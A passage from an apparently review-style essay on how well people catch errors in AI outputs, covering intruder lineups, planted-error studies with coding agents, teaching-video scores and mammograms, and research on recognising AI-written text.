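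Even then, Claude seemed to notice little except which amino acids were highlighted, and it showed no sign of understanding the surrounding protein. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids found 36% of intruders across all the trials, slightly more than Claude's 34%. Claude scored 15%, no better than guessing, in the 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the other four items.

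The highlighting can reveal the answer. In the protein trials, the genuine items had the strongest activation at their center. If the researchers had highlighted random positions in the intruder, a program that saw only the positions of the marks could have found it 80% of the time. Instead, they copied real highlighting patterns into the intruder, which reduced this to 20%. Paulo and Belrose used random highlighting in their intruders, so their judges may have found some of them by noticing scattered marks. The order of the items also mattered. Claude found 28% of intruders in the first position and 40% in the last.

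### Scoring the judge with the same trials

All these studies use the judge as a measuring instrument. They average the picks to score a topic, a group of tweets or a latent, and count a missed intruder as evidence that the set is incoherent. To score the judge instead, an experimenter would average one judge's results over many sets:

$$\mathrm{score}_s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}(i_{k,s} = \omega_k)$$

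The sum uses the same picks as model precision but runs over the $K$ sets instead of the judges. This average alone does not measure a judge's skill, because some sets may have no pattern to find. In five-item trials, a perfect judge would score 65% if 56% of the latents had a clear pattern and the rest had none. A judge who missed the pattern 44% of the time and guessed on those trials would also score 65% if every latent had a clear pattern. The human average that Paulo and Belrose report is compatible with either case.

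The experimenter therefore has to establish that each set is coherent before using it to test anyone, without relying on that person's answers. *ProxAnn* (2025), a study of methods for evaluating topic models, describes a similar precaution. Annotators may disagree because the topics are incoherent or because the task is badly defined, so the researchers first tried the task on documents they knew belonged together.

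In the protein study, Claude Sonnet scored 17% on the control latents, whose answers were known, and another Claude model, Opus, scored 86%, both with the limit of 16 tokens. They judged the same sets, so the difference must come from the judges and how their replies fitted the program. Controls this easy can expose a broken procedure or an inattentive person, which is why Prouteau and colleagues included some in their trials, but they cannot separate a good judge from an excellent one. That requires known intruders that range from obvious to subtle. The intruders also have to differ in ways that matter for the judge's real work, since Claude's success with amino acids did not extend to context.

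The trials would also have to include sets without an intruder, and let judges answer that there is none. Prouteau and colleagues came close to this in a second task, in which judges saw eight words and decided whether they came from one topic or two. Half of the sets had only one topic, so a judge could wrongly report a mixture as well as miss one. The judges agreed much less than in word intrusion, scoring 0.27 compared with 0.69 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Some of the drop must be due to the choice of topics, because the researchers deliberately mixed the most similar ones.

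## Reviewers who check AI work containing planted errors

Outside a lineup, reviewers must decide what to check and when to stop, with no guarantee that there is an error to find. Researchers have come closer to these conditions by planting errors in code from an AI agent, AI ratings of teaching videos and supposed AI readings of mammograms. In each experiment, reviewers missed more than half of the errors they weren't warned about, though for different reasons.

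### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. Most rated themselves intermediate programmers. In each task, the participant read a brief describing one function, and the agent wrote the function directly into the file. The participant could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. Before moving on, they had to run a set of automatic checks, and the code had to pass. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code.

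Each participant received two correct functions, two with a silent defect and two with a visible failure. A silent defect violated a requirement in the brief but passed the checks. A visible failure made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem.

In the Billing task, for example, the function had to add up each member's charges and subtract any refunds. The version with the silent defect ignored refunds. Rerunning the example in the brief might not reveal this, but a participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

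Participants noticed about 32 (45%) of the 71 silent defects with usable outcomes and resolved 28 (39%). Visible failures have no comparable rate, because participants could not move on until the checks passed. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that people readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible, but the design made this almost inevitable.

The visible failures were also cruder. Most of these functions returned nothing or an empty list, while the silent defects mishandled particular cases. People might have noticed an empty list even without a warning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of how crude the error was.

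The researchers do not report how often participants rejected or needlessly rewrote correct code, so the participants who fixed more defects may just have been more suspicious of all code.

### How people missed the defects

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages to the agent, their test runs and their edits to work out how far each review got.

| Where the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
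| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced a result that would have exposed the defect. Most of these participants had made some attempt to check. The most common failure was a general check, which included asking the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. Two researchers who independently classified a sample of the messages agreed on 75% of them, so the line between general and specific checks is somewhat blurred.

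Professional developers take similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, most of them at Microsoft. Some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, and the developers generally chose efficient oversight over perfect oversight. Relying on tests may be sensible if they are thorough, but it leaves developers exposed to the kind of defect that Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

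### Confidence, skill and luck

Participants were confident about defective code. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that their solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not, so an employer would have learned very little by asking them whether their code was sound.

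Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more informative, but only for comparing one person's answers with each other. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants who generally gave themselves high ratings were not measurably more thorough than the rest.

People also spent longer on the defects they fixed than on those they didn't, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of that extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent more of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. The researchers recorded everyone's gaze and heart rate with smart glasses and a watch, but neither measure reliably distinguished successful reviews from failed ones.

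More skilled programmers fixed more silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17% on average, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people do not seem to learn to catch an agent's mistakes by using agents often.

The task mattered even more. Nine of twelve participants fixed the Billing defect, but only one of twelve fixed the defect in Conflicts, where the function had to merge overlapping class times. Because one comparison sign was wrong, the function also merged classes that ran back to back. Average confidence on Conflicts was still 4.08.

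With such large differences between tasks, two silent defects per person are far too few to identify the best reviewers. Six participants fixed both and fourteen fixed neither. If all participants had been equally likely to succeed in each round, about five would have fixed both and about thirteen neither. These counts are close to what luck alone would produce, even though the group averages suggest that skill matters.

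The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. One said that learning of an unexpected failure made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. The 28% rate is probably closer to that of ordinary review, where people seldom find out quickly what they missed.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between (p = 0.046). This fits what some people told the researchers in earlier interviews. One regular AI user recalled that discovering an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". But only six participants had the correct function in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result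 as suggestive.

### Doubtful marks for teaching videos

Unlike whether a function meets its requirements, the quality of many AI outputs is a matter of judgment. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and how well the vocabulary suits a particular learner. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored twelve videos on ten of these qualities without seeing the system's scores. They then saw each AI score with a written rationale, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

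The researchers had changed 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the changes. They later discarded 8 of the changed scores that the experts could not fairly have checked. Of the remaining 26 planted errors, 9 were too generous and 17 too harsh.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They gave equally low ratings to 10% of the AI scores that were about right. These two rates are enough to calculate sensitivity and the criterion:

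$$d' = z(0.44) - z(0.10) \approx -0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(0.44) + z(0.10)\right] \approx 0.72$$

The experts could tell sound scores from planted errors moderately well but were reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on about 29% of the sound scores. They seem reluctant partly because the study did not count it as an objection when an unsure expert chose the middle of the scale.

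Dong and colleagues therefore also used the agreement ratings to calculate the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on a single cutoff. This area is the probability that an expert gives a lower agreement rating to a randomly chosen planted error than to a randomly chosen sound score, with ties counting as half. The experts' area was 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. If the two bell curves have equal widths, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.04, close to the estimate from the single cutoff.

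Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, d′ rises from about 0.73 to 1.05 and then 1.41. The experts missed nearly half of the four-point errors, even though these are the largest possible on this scale (for example, a 1 in place of a 5).

In some of those misses, the expert may have sincerely agreed with the altered score. When the experts scored the videos on their own, they agreed with one another only modestly (0.38, where 1 would be complete agreement). An expert who already thought a video was poor had no reason to object to an altered score that was too harsh. Some false alarms could likewise have been reasonable disagreements with an AI score that the researchers considered sound. A researcher set the correct scores after consulting the AI's comments, but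 four other methods based only on the experts' own scores gave almost the same area under the curve.

In other respects the task was easier than ordinary review. The experts had already watched and scored each video, so they could catch an error by noticing that the AI's score was far from their own. Dong and colleagues describe changing the scores but don't say whether they rewrote the rationales to match. If they didn't, an attentive expert could have noticed warm praise next to a low score.

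The researchers also excluded errors that an expert could recognize only with subject knowledge from outside the video, though such errors can be serious. In one biology video, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system pointed this out, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge. If the system had endorsed the mistake, the experts would probably have accepted that too.

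### Noticing an error and acting on it

The experts revised 21% of their own scores when the AI score was a planted error and 17% when it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad AI output without changing their own rating. Keeping one's own score is usually the right response in this design, so it need not be a failure to act. For example, an expert who gave a video a 4 and distrusts the AI's 1 should keep the 4.

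Moving toward the planted scores would have been more worrying, but experts rarely did so. They did it in 17% of their revisions on planted errors, or about 11 of 312 ratings. Having already committed to a score probably protected them from following bad advice, and reviewers who see the AI's answer first lack that protection.

The experts revised their ratings about 163 times in response to sound AI scores, but all of these revisions involved only about 15 of the 80 scores, so nearly all twelve experts must have revised their ratings in those cases. A common cause seems likely, such as a discussion among the experts or an unusually convincing comment from the AI. The overall revision rate is therefore a poor measure of how willing each expert was to change their mind.

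Noticing an error without fixing it matters when the reviewer is responsible for the final product. In the coding experiment, participants recognized a defect through their tests in 30 tasks but failed to fix it in four of them.

Physicians can also distrust an AI answer without reaching a better one themselves. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes physicians who diagnosed a case, saw a language model's response and then tried again. They tended to give lower ratings to responses the researchers call biased, but after seeing one, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse. The estimated effect on their answers is very imprecise (odds ratio 46, confidence interval about 6 to nearly 5,900). Keeping a first answer, which helped the teaching experts, did not help these physicians when that answer was wrong.

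### Wrong suggestions for mammograms

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers see a suggestion before making their own judgment. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a category to show with each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem trustworthy, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

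| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table also allows a rough estimate of false alarms. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists still chose another category 20.3% of the time, and when it was wrong, they corrected it 19.8% of the time. Treating these figures as a false-alarm rate and a hit rate gives a d′ of about zero, as if these radiologists could not tell right suggestions from wrong ones. For very experienced radiologists, d′ is about 0.8. Both estimates are probably too low, because rejecting a wrong suggestion but choosing another wrong category counts as a miss.

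Without readings of the same mammograms by radiologists who saw no suggestion, it is hard to tell how much of the drop the suggestions caused. Other experiments suggest that bad advice does reduce accuracy. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work in which incorrect prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided. It also cites Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians advice written by people but labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had, so the tendency to follow bad advice is not limited to advice from AI.

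Errors can do much less harm to reviewers' accuracy when they are the AI's own rather than planted. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made yes-or-no diagnoses on cases that an AI system had got wrong. They were right 63% of the time alone and 53% with the AI's prediction. Guessing would be right half the time, so these cases were already hard for people. A researcher who plants errors can put them in easy cases, where reviewers would do well alone and a wrong suggestion can therefore lower their accuracy more.

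In a third condition, the system withheld its prediction when it was likely to be wrong. Accuracy on the same cases was 62%, almost as high as without AI. But clinicians missed more true diagnoses, perhaps because some took a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Radiologists do much better at proofreading. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports containing planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones 80.0%. The radiologists were looking for errors, and some, such as misspellings, could be found from the text alone, so the results are a poor guide to how often someone relying on a wrong diagnosis would notice the mistake.

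Reviewers may also do well with errors that an AI makes naturally. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists worked with a medical language model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up statements, in 6.5% of its responses, and the researchers conclude that cardiologists usually identify them. But the 6.5% includes only the hallucinations that the cardiologists reported, so it doesn't show how many they missed. With planted errors, the researcher knows how many there were to find.

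### Size, warnings, skill and false alarms

The three main experiments recorded different kinds of success, so their detection rates cannot show which profession reviews AI best.

| | Coding agent | Teaching videos | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 36 programmers | 12 teaching experts | 27 radiologists |
| What counts as a catch | Fixing the defect | Low agreement with the AI score | Giving the correct category |
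| Catches | 39% of silent defects | 44% | 20% to 46%, by experience |
| False alarms | Not reported | 10% | Roughly 18% to 20% |
| Items with an error | 4 of 6 tasks, 2 with a warning | 34 of 120 scores | 12 of the last 40 |
| Own answer recorded first | No | Yes | No |

The teaching-video experiment gives the clearest evidence that larger errors are easier to catch, because its errors differ on a single scale. Size is harder to define for code. The Conflicts defect was a single wrong comparison sign, while the Billing defect ignored every refund, which might explain why far more people fixed the Billing defect. But character count is a poor measure of size, since one wrong character can also make a program crash as soon as someone runs it. The number of examples a reviewer would naturally try that give a visibly wrong result probably matters more.

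Warnings direct attention to errors people might otherwise overlook. *CARE* (2026) reports a study in which three clinicians each compared 25 AI-written summaries with their source documents. Software flagged possible omissions and false statements in some of the summaries, chosen at random. All three highlighted more of the actual omissions when they saw the flags. The researchers did not record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, so it is unclear whether the flags made them more alert or they simply copied the software's suggestions.

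A missing warning can falsely reassure reviewers. One participant in the coding experiment said that after the tests and compulsory checks had passed, "I assumed the solution was correct", although the instructions had warned against this. A checking tool can therefore help reviewers detect the errors it flags while making them less likely to search for others.

Skill helped in both experiments that compared levels of experience, but even the most skilled groups missed many errors. Advanced programmers failed to fix 43% of silent defects, and very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category for 54.5% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training were much less prone to follow the AI uncritically (odds ratio 0.09), though the researchers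 want larger groups to confirm the size of that effect. The skill also has to match the error. Teaching experience did not help the experts recognize a mistake about cell division in the biology video.

Only Dong and colleagues measured false alarms directly. Their experts made about 137 correct objections to planted errors and about 96 mistaken objections to sound scores, so roughly four in ten objections were mistaken. That share would be higher if errors were rarer, as they usually are in daily work. The corresponding share for the programmers is unknown. A programmer might have fixed every silent defect by rewriting every function by hand, but then there would have been no reason to use the agent.

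### What a lineup could have measured

A lineup could have produced several of these results. Dong and colleagues' area under the curve can be read directly as a lineup score. An expert who sees one planted error and one sound score, and has to pick the worse one, would be expected to find the error 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a ten-item lineup, a d′ of 1.13 implies a detection rate of about 38%, compared with 10% by chance. This estimate assumes that the bell curves have equal widths and that seeing the items together doesn't help the expert.

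A lineup could also have shown that larger errors are easier to find, that one coding defect is harder to spot than another, and that experienced reviewers outperform beginners. Target-absent lineups would have supplied the false-alarm rate that the coding experiment lacks. Each person could have reviewed many more items, because picking the odd function out of ten may take less time than completing a programming task.

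But a lineup of functions would have prevented the most common way of missing a silent defect. Suppose a judge sees ten versions of the Conflicts function, each with its output for the same timetable. Nine keep back-to-back classes separate and one merges them. The difference shows the judge which requirement to check, even if the judge would not have thought to test it. In the coding experiment, people failed to produce output that revealed the defect in 34 tasks. Many of them might have found the defect in a lineup, and their scores would then not have reflected this failure in their reviews.

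A lineup also ensures that reviewers give the items some attention. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed clinicians reported checking an average of about 70% of the content that generative AI drafted for them. Those who trusted the tools more reported checking less, while those who had encountered errors before reported checking more. The clinicians may have sensibly focused on the passages most likely to be wrong, but the survey does not show whether they did. Either way, reviewers miss errors in passages they don't read, even if they would easily have found those errors in a lineup.

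An ordinary lineup also could not have shown how trust develops. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and Dissanayake and colleagues saw signs that a single correct function made programmers less careful again. A judge who knows that every lineup contains an odd item has no reason to relax after a run of normal items. An experimenter could imitate such a run with a long series of target-absent lineups, but the judges would still know that their task was to find odd items.

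A lineup ends when the judge picks an item, so it cannot show whether a programmer would go on to repair the defect, or whether a physician who distrusted the AI's answer would reach a better diagnosis. None of the three main experiments also gave its reviewers a lineup, so it is unknown whether the programmers who fixed silent defects would also have been the best at picking a faulty function out of ten.

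## How judging AI outputs differs from reading plots

A judge can take in twenty small scatterplots almost at once but has to read twenty functions or summaries one after another, so the plot experiments are an uncertain guide to how well people would find a bad AI output among good ones. Oddness is also a poor sign of error in text and code, since an unusual output can be right while a typical one is wrong.

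### Looking and reading

In the ten experiments that Majumder and colleagues combined, people took about 46 seconds on average to judge a lineup of twenty plots. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combines 190 studies and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading twenty 500-word AI answers once takes 42 minutes, more than fifty times as long as judging an average plot lineup.

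The judge may need to read the answers more than once, because they have to remember the third while reading the seventeenth. Reading code also relies on memory, since the meaning of a line often depends on what an earlier line stored.

Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, studied how people compare many AI responses. They gave 24 graduate students 25 responses from each of two language models and up to ten minutes to list differences between the models. Each student did this for two different prompts, once with a scrolling list and once with a grid that showed responses side by side and highlighted similarities. With the list, many students forgot what they had concluded about one model while reading the other's responses. In earlier trials, some people found the task so exhausting that they asked to stop after about eight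 minutes.

The students found more differences with the grid. They also spent longer on it, 9.7 minutes versus 8.8, which may explain part of the gain. In a separate task with only nine short emails, the grid made no measurable difference to people's speed or success. Layout therefore seems to matter most when there is too much text to remember. But the students were comparing two groups of responses. This is easier in one respect than finding a single odd response, because a difference between groups can appear many times.

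Highlighting can also hide an error. One feature gave the same color to sentences that used similar words in similar places. A student who saw a similar sentence highlighted said, "I didn't read the sentence completely". In a lineup of accident summaries, "three workers were injured" and "five workers were injured" would probably get the same color, and this student might have missed the incorrect number. Another view listed similar sentences under one another and grayed out repeated words, which would have left "five" in black. A reviewer's score in such a lineup would depend partly on the software.

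Long sessions may tire people. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people to judge whether news fragments came from a person or a machine. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, when people increasingly called everything fake. The evidence is shaky because the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, or about two each, but also says that everyone judged at least five fragments, so it is unclear how many people reached 30.

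### The odd answer may be the right one

A correct pick shows only that an output is unusual, but a reviewer looking for errors may be tempted to treat it as wrong.

Rejecting an AI answer because it differs from the others can be risky. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 language models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so for about nine in ten of the questions that the vote got wrong, some model had given the right answer. In a lineup of the 15 answers, a reviewer who rejected the unusual one would sometimes have rejected the only correct one.

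In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when AI outputs disagree. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed each person one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Participants could not look anything up.

Unanimous passages were very persuasive. Of the people who had first given the right answer, all seven who read two wrong passages changed their minds, as did eight of the nine who read three. When only two of three passages were wrong, 11 of 16 people still abandoned their correct answer. People who had started with a wrong answer followed a correct majority about as often, in 27 of 38 cases. People seem to have responded much more to the number of passages on each side than to whether the passages were right.

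People who saw two conflicting passages understood the information better, after controlling for the number of correct passages, and several said the conflict had made them read more carefully. Lee and colleagues found no such benefit with three passages, perhaps because readers could easily side with the majority. In a ten-item lineup with one dissenting output, the majority is even larger. Asking reviewers to pick the most different item is harmless in itself, but a reviewer who then "corrects" that item to match the other nine may introduce an error.

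### When all ten summaries are wrong

Suppose the accident report lists three injured workers on page 2, and a correction on page 40 adds a fourth, who went to hospital that evening. An AI system writes ten summaries of the report, and all ten give the number of injured workers as three.

If all ten summaries in a lineup give the same wrong number, a judge who compares them closely will find that they agree, which looks like confirmation. A judge who has to pick one will choose based on something else, such as an unusual opening sentence. A judge who is allowed to answer "none" and does so will get full marks even though all ten summaries are false, because no summary differs from the rest in any way that matters.

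Now suppose one of the ten summaries takes account of page 40 and gives the number as "four". Careful judges will pick it as the odd one out, even though it is the only accurate summary. The more judges pick it, the stronger the evidence that it differs from the others.

How often each situation arises depends on how consistently the system makes the mistake. If each summary independently contains the false number with probability *q*, the probability that exactly one of ten contains it is

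$$10\,q\,(1-q)^9$$

When *q* is 10%, the chance that exactly one summary is false is about 39%. When *q* is 90%, that almost never happens, and there is a 39% chance that exactly one summary is right and a 35% chance that none is. A lineup of a system's own outputs is therefore suited to mistakes the system makes occasionally, but it can mislead reviewers about mistakes the system makes habitually.

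Language models are known to make habitual mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions and generated 15 further answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers than smaller ones did, but as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The models date from 2024, so the rates may differ in newer ones.

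Tan and colleagues also tested software that treats disagreement among a model's answers as a sign of error, as a judge in a lineup might. The area under its ROC curve, which would be 0.5 for guessing, was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. This failure follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors, which leave no disagreement to detect, but a human judge who sees only the answers would have the same problem.

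Summaries are likely to share some faults. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a research survey, reports that language models tend to overgeneralize from their sources. It also cites an experiment in which people with good reading comprehension understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, possibly because the summary left out critical details. If a system routinely turns "some patients improved" into "patients improved", the decoys will contain the same exaggeration as the target.

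Taking decoys from a different model may expose some of these errors. A second, larger model consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which the first model made self-consistent errors. But in the Colombian study, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though some agreement is inevitable because multiple-choice questions have few wrong options.

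*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known outcomes. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation is automatic, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even so, a reviewer should not treat agreement among three companies' models as three independent confirmations.

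### Evidence outside the lineup

A lineup can reveal only differences between its items, but many errors can be found only by comparing an output with something outside the lineup. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI systems that turn medical consultations into written notes. In one test, a dentist's instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day came out as at least ten minutes. An orthodontist might find ten minutes suspiciously short, but would need the recording to know what the dentist said.

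In other cases the missing evidence is a calculation or a test. If the accident report lists $40,000 of repairs and $25,000 of lost stock, and every summary gives the total as $75,000, comparing the summaries will not reveal the error, but adding the two numbers will, in a few seconds and without decoys. The silent defects in code likewise showed up only when someone ran an example that triggered them.

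Comparing outputs can also reveal more differences than a reviewer can follow up. O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that when different AI products wrote notes on the same consultation, only 35.8% of statements were consistent between them. In a lineup of such notes, a false statement would be one of many differences, most of them perhaps harmless.

### What is missing

Omissions are especially hard to catch because the reader has no wrong sentence to question. They are also common. O'Kane and colleagues report that AI systems made unsupported statements in about 1.5% of sentences in their notes and left out relevant content from about 3.5% of sentences in the transcripts. Reviewers classed 44% of the unsupported statements and 17% of the omissions as serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

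One benchmark suggests that AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had AI systems review ten psychology papers in which he had planted 100 errors, some by changing the text and others by deleting part of it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reviewer might ask whether they had run other analyses and reported only the successful ones.

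The benchmark tested only machines, so it cannot show how many omissions a human reviewer would miss. Litvak did not measure false positives, and the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. His first set of errors was too easy for the models, and he made the later set harder partly by deleting text, which makes it less surprising that the errors no system caught were deletions.

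A lineup could make some omissions much easier to find. If nine accident summaries mention that an alarm failed and one does not, a judge comparing them can notice the omission without having read the original report. A judge who saw only that one summary would have no reason to think of an alarm.

Comparing outputs does not help a judge notice a missing fact when all of them leave it out. It also helps less when each output leaves out something different, as summaries normally do. One summary of an accident may omit the alarm, another the weather and a third the contractor's name. A judge can see that all three have gaps, but needs to know about accidents, or about this one, to recognize that only the alarm matters.

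### Length, tone and polish

Surface features affect plot lineups too, so experimenters draw every plot in the same style. Doing the same for text is harder because its style and content are not separate. An experimenter can remove bullet points from a summary fairly safely, but changing its tone from confident to cautious may change the summary's meaning.

Readers also misinterpret surface features. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI system. They usually found the AI text easier to read but tended to assume the easier text was human. This tendency was about 40% weaker, on the statistical model's scale, among people who received feedback on their answers. When passages conflicted, some of Lee and colleagues' participants likewise picked the more fluent or logical one, although fluency had no bearing on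 which country had more Nobel laureates.

A judge may also respond to a feature that nobody can identify. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with an AI chatbot and warned about half of them that software would scan their work for AI text. Then 251 judges saw pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned one, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece in 54% of 1,999 comparisons (p = 0.0002). None of the text features Tabach measured, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, differed between the groups.

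Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something the measurements missed. That is possible, and it would support the main appeal of the lineup, which is that nobody has to name the feature in advance. But the p-value is valid only if the comparisons were independent, and they all involved the work of the same 21 people. Many judges could have chosen the same few unusually personal pieces in one group, just as many members of a panel can pick the same odd plot when they all see one lineup. The result shows that judges preferred these particular pieces, but it is weak evidence about the effect of warning writers.

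### Who can recognize AI text

Most people are poor at telling AI text from human text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that covered text, images and voices. Seventeen reported that people were not reliably better than chance at telling AI output from human output, and six reported that they were. Of 24 separate results for text, Ramos found only two clearly above chance.

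In one study, 21 women chatted with a partner that could be a person or an AI system. Those who knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. A lineup always gives this kind of warning, because it tells judges to look for something odd.

The review probably understates what some individuals can do, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each result from the number of people, regardless of how many texts each person judged. In one study, two raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet by this method their result is not clearly better than guessing. The method is reasonable for estimating how well people do in general, but not for finding out whether a particular person has a skill.

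The study by Loth and colleagues also found that participants could not distinguish the two kinds of text, but about 98% of its fragments were machine-written, so it had few human texts for comparison.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found very large differences between individuals. Participants read articles, half by journalists and half by a language model, and labeled each one as human or AI. The table compares people on the same 60 articles, with d′ calculated from the average rates.

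| | Rarely or never used AI for writing | Often used AI for writing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5 |
| AI articles caught | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | about 52% | about 4% |
| d′ | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The novices were almost guessing, yet they were nearly as confident as the frequent users. The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, some of which a model had rewritten to avoid detection. In plot lineups, by contrast, education and other background differences had only weak effects.

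The two groups also relied on different cues. Frequent users recognized words that AI models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", along with formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. Novices treated a neutral tone and any fancy word as signs of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the opposite was true.

Five people are too few to show that using AI makes people good at spotting AI text. Russell and colleagues found one excellent judge in their first group of five, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. The new recruits also did well, so the first result was probably not luck. But people who edit AI text for a living may be unusually attentive readers. When the model changed, one of these five judges caught only 17% of articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of those it had rewritten to sound more human.

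Recognizing AI style is also a different skill from finding an AI's mistakes. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered questions about which steps in an AI model's written reasoning depended on which others. They were right 29% of the time, slightly better than chance, and nobody reached 50%. Frequent AI users did no better than the rest. In a lineup of ten AI summaries, the word "crucial" might appear in every one, so knowing it as a sign of AI wouldn't help someone pick out the target. Familiarity with AI text could help only if the target departs from the usual style.

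### What a lineup can reveal

Some anomalies are such departures, and comparison with normal outputs may help with these as much as it helps plot readers. One of the people Gero and colleagues observed, a journalist, was testing instructions for an AI system. She had hesitated to look at many responses at once, but when she viewed 50 together, she noticed that one had failed. A faulty response would have broken the web application in which she planned to use the instructions. Nobody had planted the failure, so it is unknown whether she missed others.

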